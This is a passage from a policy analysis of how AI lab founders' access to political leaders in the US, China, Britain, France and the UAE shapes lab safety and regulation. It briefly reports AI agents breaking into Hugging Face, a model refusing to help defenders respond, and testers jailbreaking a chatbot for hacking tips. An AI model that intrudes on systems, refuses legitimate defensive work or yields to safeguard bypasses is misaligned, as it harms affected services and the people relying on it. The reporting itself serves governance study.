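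OpenAI's experience two weeks later makes a feud less convincing as the whole explanation. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did. Yet on June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its best product, the new GPT-5.6 models, only to a small number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

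The two labs were treated differently, however: OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order afterwards and had to take models away from paying customers. OpenAI may have received a quieter warning because of its access. Officials may also have learned from the confusion over Fable that delaying a release is easier than reversing one. We can't separate these explanations using only these two cases, because OpenAI had better access and also came second.

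Both interventions hurt the labs more than the Accord has so far. Anthropic spent 19 days without its strongest models while its rivals kept selling theirs, and no lab would have accepted that voluntarily. If the models were dangerous, this is the best example of the state enforcing caution when competition discouraged it. Nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether they were dangerous, because the models had not failed any published test.

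### Licensing without a license

Although the June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing, a lab that has seen the government remove a rival's model will want approval before its next release. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis. Think tanks on the left and the right agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

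The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that the public therefore doesn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, to obtain information about the framework. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any in early November.

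The government has good reason to keep its exact test of hacking ability secret, since a lab could train a model to score just below the threshold, and criminals might learn which attacks officials fear most. But it could publish which companies have to take part, how long a review may last and how to appeal. If those rules aren't public, outsiders can't tell whether a delayed model was dangerous or its maker was out of favor. A friendly lab could also get a quick approval that outsiders couldn't distinguish from a clean test result.

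Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this approach a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposes regulation but intervenes in one company after another. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of an administration that prefers its own discretion to ordinary rules. Hegseth's January memo is a partial exception, because it set a general rule for Pentagon contracts. But it only specified which clause officials had to include, without stating that a company refusing the clause would become a supply chain risk.

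The administration pushed for fewer limits in February and more in June. This change is easier to explain if officials wanted to decide for themselves how people could use the models than if their aim was either safety or speed. A government can want an unrestricted model for its own army and a restricted one for everybody else, especially foreigners. Such control would make labs more careful about dangers that worry the government, such as hacking by a foreign power, but less careful about dangers that come from the government itself, including the surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had refused to support.

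The government would have most of this control over a lab even if the lab had no access to its leaders. Anthropic could have avoided the demand for "any lawful use" by not selling to the Pentagon, but the export controls would still have applied to it. A lab that keeps its distance from Washington loses its chance to argue with officials and is still subject to their power.

### Whether other labs would be deterred

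Losing the Pentagon contract would have mattered little to Anthropic financially, because it brought in at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of the $65 billion annual rate the company's revenue had reached by August 2026. The larger risk was to its other business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

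Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's announcement and prevented much of this damage. A lab deciding whether to risk the same punishment has to guess whether a court would protect it too. In the earlier example of a leader who punishes caution, the expected penalty was 10 and the lab's margin was 4, so the lab would continue its safety effort only if it expected the courts to undo more than 60 percent of the penalty. Anthropic might have judged that likely in August, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September gave it less reason to.

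The two rulings also give other labs different incentives. Lin found that the government objected mainly to Anthropic's publicity and would plausibly have made a quiet deal with the company. A lab that believes this might keep its restrictions but stop talking about them, which would make them harder for outsiders to check. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the restrictions themselves can justify exclusion, so the safer choice for a lab is to drop them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

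There is some evidence of fear in the industry. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members worried about being treated the same way, without any findings or process, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. But none of this shows that another lab dropped a restriction because of what happened to Anthropic. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised such concerns, those vendors may have had little caution of this kind to deter. Their employees were less compliant, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

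Anthropic's return to the White House is the best evidence against lasting deterrence. Trump had said in February that the government would never do business with the company again. By April 17, Amodei was discussing the Mythos model with senior White House officials. He had dinner with Trump on September 27, two days after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, and signed the Accord on September 29. Anthropic had not accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it petitioned for a rehearing in October.

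Other labs might not recover in the same way. Officials wanted Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using within weeks of its announcement in April. A company with an ordinary model would have had much less to offer. The dinner also did not end the punishment, since the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was still in force in November.

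## China: meetings with Xi Jinping and what they mean for lab safety

Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese lab couldn't expect to do the same, because the Communist Party controls the courts as well as the ministries. The Chinese case can therefore show how access to state leaders affects lab safety when the state is far stronger than the lab.

### Who met the leaders

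On January 20, 2025, the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then went straight to a symposium with Premier Li Qiang at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The other guests included bankers, a robotics expert and a champion gymnast.

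President Xi Jinping held his own symposium, for private companies, on February 17. The official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, lists six speakers: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, sat in the front row but were not among the speakers.

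Li has since hosted the founders of two other labs.

| Date | Host and subject | Lab founder present | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Li, on the draft annual government report | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Asked for his views |
| February 17, 2025 | Xi, on private business | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Listened |
| January 19, 2026 | Li, on the draft report and five-year plan | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Spoke |
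| April 10, 2026 | Li, on the economy | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Asked for his views |
| July 13, 2026 | Li, on the economy | None | |

Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* covers Yan's visit, which came ten days after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) reports that by April senior leaders had met "pretty much every major" Chinese developer of such models. Zhipu, another leading lab, had no reported speaker at any of these five meetings. The four company heads who spoke in July came from an oil company, a retailer, a machinery group and a computer maker, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *重要节点，总理主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会，8人现场发言* (2026).

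### What an invitation means

In China, the party chooses which executives attend meetings and what they discuss, whereas an American executive who lobbies a president usually brings a request. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) explains that the January 2025 symposium was a step in revising the Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of policy, so Liang was there to comment on a text that officials had already drafted. At Xi's symposium, the six executives spoke before Xi told entrepreneurs to be patriotic, obey the law, strengthen their core businesses and bring their thinking into line with the party's view of the economy. Jensen Huang can call the Commerce Secretary when he wants to reach Trump, but there is no public sign that Liang has a similar route to Xi.

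A founder who meets Xi mainly gains standing. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, describes how Chinese commentators studied footage of Xi's symposium and drew seating charts to work out which companies he favored. They paid most attention to Ma, who had kept out of sight since 2020, when officials stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public. Founders can lose that standing quickly. Xi had held a friendly symposium for entrepreneurs in July 2020, only months before officials blocked Ant's share sale.

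A banker or provincial governor who sees Liang in the front row knows it is safe to help DeepSeek. This probably makes *F*, the value of the leader's favor, larger in China than in the United States. But favor makes a lab more careful only if the leader rewards caution, and the official accounts of Xi's symposium and of Li's January 2026 meeting don't mention AI safety. In April, Li asked for AI to spread faster through manufacturing, according to Flanders-China's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*, and in July he asked for more large-scale commercial use. A founder hoping for another invitation would have learned from these meetings that he should build quickly, but not how long he should test.

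### The state's means of control

Chinese labs get much of what they need from officials. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Local governments offer companies office space, some computing power and introductions to city and provincial leaders, and people often called the introductions the most valuable. Superiors judge these leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A serious AI accident could threaten stability, but a successful lab helps with the other three goals from the start, so a local leader has more reason to speed a lab up than to slow it down.

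The central and local governments also want shares in AI startups. The national AI fund already holds voting shares in DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model. According to Graylin, DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on investors expecting long-term state support. If investors are right, DeepSeek would lose less from an accident than an ordinary company would, which lowers *L*. Labs with foreign customers have a reason to refuse state money, because ownership by Beijing can deter buyers. MiniMax, for example, earns more than 70 percent of its revenue outside China.

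The state has limited control over Chinese labs through computing power, because the labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips that they use through partners abroad. People at the conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. That control may grow as Chinese factories make more advanced chips, since the government helps decide who gets them.

Since 2023, every lab that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The standard's first category of forbidden output is content that violates "core socialist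 values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

Other controls are newer; China has published some of them, while others come from journalists' reports. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026) and *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) describe a published travel rule. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) recounts for Taiwanese readers the much tighter limits on AI staff described by Bloomberg's unnamed sources. On exports, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers a draft list from the commerce ministry, while Graylin cites earlier reports by Reuters and the Financial Times.

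| | Published rule or draft | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Since September 15, 2026, officials can stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to industrial or technological security, or if they have broken technology export rules | Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to go abroad; the spouses and children of some executives now need it too |
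| Exports | A draft of October 16, 2026, would control 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents | In July 2026, officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones |

The reported travel limits are meant to keep knowledge in China, but they would also give a founder a personal reason to stay in officials' favor, since officials could block a family holiday. The sources told Bloomberg that officials feared technology leaks, a fear that grew after Meta bought the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

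The draft export list looks more like a safety measure, because the commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. An official who has to approve a model before it goes abroad could ask for tests first. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and it doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, where a criminal could still do a lot of damage. These gaps make more sense if the main aim is to keep rivals from copying Chinese technology than if it is to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that exporters have to register in advance even before the list is final, so labs already have one more reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

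Good standing with state leaders doesn't protect a lab from its regulators. On September 23, 2026, Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that both labs were due to brief the United Nations Security Council on AI that same day.

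### What Chinese labs have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find dangers, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their safety practices and research the risks of advanced systems. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that these commitments closely resemble those of Western labs. Like the Western commitments, they don't name a level of danger at which a company would have to stop, so a lab could keep all of them without delaying a model.

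China's most detailed document on severe AI risks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, and sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend its release or development. In a companion study, the laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models and found none past a red line, though today's models are far more capable. The framework would be a demanding commitment for any lab that adopted it, because it can require the lab to stop, but adoption is voluntary.

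The commercial labs publish much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, which grades companies mainly on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D and Alibaba's cloud division a D−. None of the three had published its own safety framework. Meta and xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+.

These grades don't suggest that access to state leaders changes how much a Chinese lab publishes. Liang's lab and Zhipu got the same grade, although Liang had by then met both Xi and Li, and Zhipu's founders had no reported meeting with either at the symposiums. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, before any of these meetings. Still, three companies are far too few to rule out an effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about what labs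 do in private, and a Chinese lab may send its regulator test results that it never publishes.

### Human control and open source

Xi had rarely spoken about AI in public before July 17, 2026, when he opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. He made four main points, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He called for encouraging open source and using it to speed up innovation and industrial development, and for making sure that AI always stays under human control. He also called for respect for different cultures and better global governance.

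Experts responding to the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* agreed that Xi was giving safety more attention. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, when Chinese models were too weak to make it seem urgent. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found that the speech contained Xi's first known warning about "loss of control" of AI in particular. But she cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used the idea even more broadly, to include preserving human judgment.

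Xi's first two points are hard to combine. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference and said it would be the world's largest open-source model, as PBS reported. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A lab that follows Xi's advice on open source therefore gives up one of the simplest ways to keep a model under control.

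There is also a safety argument for open models. Loke, Graylin and Triolo recall that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, defenders turned to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 because an American model had refused to help them. Outside researchers can also study an open model for flaws without asking its maker. But both benefits would remain if models were tested for dangerous abilities before release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Beijing to require more of that testing. The speech called for new laws, systems for monitoring risks and plans for emergencies.

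Xi's emphasis on openness may also reduce the pressure to race. Loke argues that Beijing is implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Under the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, that would make Xi's language less dangerous than Trump's talk of a contest with no second place. Chinese labs also tend to see human-level AI as one long-term goal among several. But they still compete fiercely with each other. The Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on display in 2025 and far fewer a year later, as weaker developers dropped out. A lab struggling to survive may cut its testing even if Xi isn't worried about China coming second.

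### Whether labs follow the speech or the checks

No Chinese lab is publicly known to have delayed a model because of Xi's July 2026 speech, so it is unclear whether a leader's words are enough to make labs more careful about severe risks. Companies do study such speeches for guidance, and officials soon acted on this one's theme. They published version 3.0 of a national AI safety governance framework on September 14 and agreed to the incident channel with Washington later that month. But the framework only makes recommendations, and a briefing at the United Nations requires almost nothing of a lab.

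Alternatively, labs may provide the political control that officials test for, but little other safety work. Graylin heard considerable support for this view in Shanghai. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Labs treated safety as complying with the rules, which they already found burdensome, and losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. They also paid fairly little attention to people using AI for biological, chemical or nuclear attacks.

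Triolo, at the same conference, was impressed by how far Chinese thinking on safety had moved in a year. His account conflicts less with Graylin's than it appears to, because Graylin described commercial labs and regulators, while Triolo mostly described research institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a large system for testing models, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic risks. China clearly has people who could check a model for these risks. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba before release, or that its test results affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also builds its own models, so competitors might reasonably object to handing theirs over.

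Graylin's evidence comes from the week of Xi's speech, so it can't show how labs responded to the speech. It does show that years of official talk about "controllable" AI had not made loss of control a priority for them. The content rules had a much clearer effect, because a lab that fails the test can't register its model. The December 2024 commitments lack this kind of outside check, which works even though labs dislike it.

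Some of the labs blame Washington for their limited testing. Several people told Graylin that labs short of chips are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would sell China more computing power if it really cared about safety. The argument has some merit, since testing a large model takes many of the same chips as training one. But these labs also want the chips for commercial reasons, and nothing would stop them from using extra chips to train a bigger model. They also already find enough computing power to run the content tests.

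The evidence so far favors the view that Chinese labs meet the requirements the state checks. Those requirements could cover safety as well as political control. If the laws Xi asked for require models to pass tests for hacking and weapons capabilities before release, Chinese labs would probably comply, as they do with the content rules, and the state could impose real caution faster than Washington has. A lab with a friend in the leadership might then try to release its model without the tests, and access to leaders would affect safety in a way it hasn't yet.

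## Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates

Chinese labs adapted to the content rules because a regulator can refuse to register their models. In Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), lab leaders have also been close to the head of government. The three countries differ in whether a separate body, with its own staff and powers, stands between that head of government and the lab.

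### Britain

On May 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. According to the joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the executives, as reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

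The statement doesn't record any request from the labs, but they had good reason to like what Sunak offered. The "agile" approach to regulation he favored meant no new AI law for the time being, and he gave them an early say in any later rules. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the international discussion of AI safety. He also wanted the labs to work with a new government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and they agreed.

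That November, Sunak hosted world leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its first task was to set up tests for powerful new models "before they launch", according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The leading labs agreed at the summit to cooperate on testing, but no law required them to hand over a model.

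At first, some leading AI companies did not let the British institute, AISI, test their models before release. Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without such a test, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then at Meta, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. AISI said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. That model may have been Google's, which would make the two accounts consistent. That May, Research Professional News reported that a House of Commons committee had called the lack of access to future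 models a "major concern".

Access improved later that year. The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024 (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), though some were already public. Together with its American counterpart, the institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

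The institute now has about 100 technical staff and £360 million in government funding. The Star reports that the institute's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. The testers have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. They tell the companies what they find, and the companies try to fix it. This work probably makes accidents less likely, and it would be unlikely without the access that began at Downing Street. But the institute doesn't learn how labs train their models, and it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders often can't tell whether a lab fixed a problem.

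On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich, according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, so critics saw the new name as a gesture to Trump. The change narrowed the institute's subject, but the institute still studies severe risks, including biological weapons and whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

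On the day of the speech, the government also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed another with OpenAI that July, covering public services, investment in data centers and the exchange of technical information with the institute. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed in December. Computer Weekly described it as giving scientists access to advanced models and helping to streamline the government. These agreements made the government a partner and possible customer of the labs that its own institute tests, but none obliged a lab to delay a model. A minister who hopes for a new data center has a reason not to embarrass the company that might build it, although there is no public evidence that the institute softened a finding for this reason.

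People also move between government and AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to AISI, and had worked at OpenAI. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the Bletchley summit, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing a state research agency. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing Clifford from particular decisions. Some of this movement is unavoidable, because an institute that needs to understand frontier models has to recruit people who have built or funded them. Officials can at least remove the financial conflict by selling their stakes,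 as Hogarth did, though at a high price to themselves.

### The missing British law

Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not introduced an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it legislates at home.

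The delay caused problems in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before release. It wanted American officials to review them first "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The request may not fully explain why Anthropic limited access, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the company had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

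The Trump administration reversed its decision within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, told Parliament that ministers had worked with the labs and the US government to keep the institute's access. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland to the United Nations in New York. Narayan also said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

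British access to leaders therefore restored the testing, but only after another leader's request had interrupted it. When the labs had to choose between the two governments, they had nothing to lose under British law by refusing the institute and a good deal to lose in Washington, where officials had used export controls against Anthropic that June. A British legal requirement would have given the labs something to lose in Britain too, although it would not have removed the pressure from Washington, and a lab could have responded by keeping its model out of Britain.

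Members of Parliament reached a similar conclusion in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". It found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of powers to obtain a model, to make developers report incidents and to stop a release.

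The government may get some of these powers through a clause it proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a lab's model, for example, the lab could count as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the clause and may be describing its widest reading. Narayan had spoken more cautiously in October of "considering" how the bill could cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

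Burnham's main proposal is international. On November 30 he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
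3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had talked to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and pressed both on what their own research showed. Hassabis then endorsed Burnham's call, saying he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", VandeHei and Allen report. The endorsement placed no constraints on Google DeepMind, because the guardrails don't yet set a limit that a model could exceed or a penalty for exceeding it. The institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

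The institute gave Burnham a strong argument for acting sooner. In a letter he asked it to publish, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A compact that covered American and Chinese labs could do more than a British law, but it needs the agreement of Trump, who opposes global regulation of AI. If Britain waits for his agreement before it legislates, he can delay a British law without discussing it.

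### France

The French lab Mistral had access to the government through a former minister, Cédric O. He was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then his digital minister until 2022. In 2023 he became an adviser to Mistral, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had just founded. He bought founding shares for less than €200, and the French press valued them at about €23 million by December 2023. France's ethics authority had restricted his dealings with former government colleagues, and he denied any conflict of interest. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI. The state had a small financial interest in Mistral because its investment bank, Bpifrance, had invested in the company's first funding round.

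Mistral wanted the European Union's AI Act to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the general-purpose models behind them. Mensch compared these models to programming languages, which people can use for good or bad. Mistral, with a few dozen employees, also had more to fear from compliance costs than Google did. The weakness in Mensch's argument is that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, a rule for recruiters and hospitals won't apply to the person who asks it to.

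Macron wanted a European competitor to the American labs. In November 2023 France, joined by Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the last weeks of negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The law the EU adopted in 2024 was much stricter than their proposal.

| | What France, Germany and Italy proposed | What the AI Act requires |
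|---|---|---|
| Information about every model | A "model card" describing its abilities and limits, under a code of conduct | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Testing, reduction of severe risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Which models those are | No separate category | Presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
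| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

France got some of what it wanted. The Act frees open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of severe, large-scale harm. That helped Mistral, which had become known for its open models. The law also lets labs show that they comply by following a code of practice, which resembles the French idea but is backed by fines. Macron complained that under the compromise Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce. France held out until February 2, 2024, when all the member states approved the text.

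Mistral plausibly influenced the French position, but its influence is difficult to measure. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, said during the negotiations that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. Yet Germany and Italy took the same position although neither had a former minister at Mistral, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Macron had also courted technology companies before Mistral existed. The French campaign looks more like attempted than successful corrosive capture, because most of the binding rules survived.

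Mistral's next steps weakened Macron's case for it. On February 26, 2024, less than four weeks after that vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. It released its strongest new model, Mistral Large, without making the weights public. Members of the European Parliament complained that a company they had known as Europe's independent, open-source alternative was now a partner of a large American company. French officials had argued for light rules partly to keep such a company independent, though the investment was small and a lab that needs computing power has few other places to get it.

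In May 2024 Mistral signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul, which asked each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit. Mistral had not published one by the time Macron hosted that summit in Paris in February 2025. Days before it opened, Macron urged French television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot. There is no public sign that he also asked the company for its framework.

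The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In early July, Mensch joined dozens of European chief executives in asking the EU to pause parts of the law for two years. A week later, when the Commission published the code of practice, Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign. For the most capable models, the code requires a written safety framework, assessments of severe risks before release and reports of serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral thus accepted from the EU a duty that it had previously taken on voluntarily but not fulfilled. It probably did so because the law applied to it either way and the code was the simplest way to comply.

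### United Arab Emirates

In the UAE, the leading AI company and the state share leaders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the national security adviser and a brother of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, and the council that has set Abu Dhabi's AI policy since January 2024. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on that council.

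G42 and the Emirati government both wanted advanced American chips, the government because it hopes AI will replace some of its oil income. The main obstacle was the US government's fear that the chips, or the knowledge of how to use them, would reach China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, but by early 2024 it was removing the equipment and had sold the investments. That April, Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement with assurances to both governments.

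Access to Trump then brought much larger plans. Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025. During Trump's trip to Abu Dhabi that May, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build, with OpenAI as one of its first users. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

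G42's safety rules are surprisingly demanding. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and, unlike Mistral, published a framework by the Paris summit. The *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) covers biological threats and cyberattacks, and matches each level of dangerous ability with safeguards against misuse and security against theft. Unlike the Accord, it requires G42 to restrict a model's release if it can't provide the safeguards, and to pause further development if it can't provide the security.

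An internal board of G42 managers applies the framework. They could enforce it against an engineer, but they seem much less likely to enforce it against the chairman. He is also the national security adviser, so a ministry that wanted to intervene would have to confront him too. The framework has not faced a hard test in public. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open reasoning model built on a Chinese one. At 32 billion parameters, it was far smaller than the leading models and unlikely to reach a threshold that would have forced G42 to stop.

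The Commerce Department can enforce the chip conditions by refusing the next license. But the conditions deal mainly with where the chips are and who uses them. G42 could comply with the rules against diversion to China and still train a model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon. Washington has the leverage to add conditions about testing models.

The enforcer may also have conflicting interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. World Liberty denied that the deal was connected to decisions about chips. Even if that is right, an American official who found a violation at G42 would have to report it to a president whose family does business with G42's chairman.

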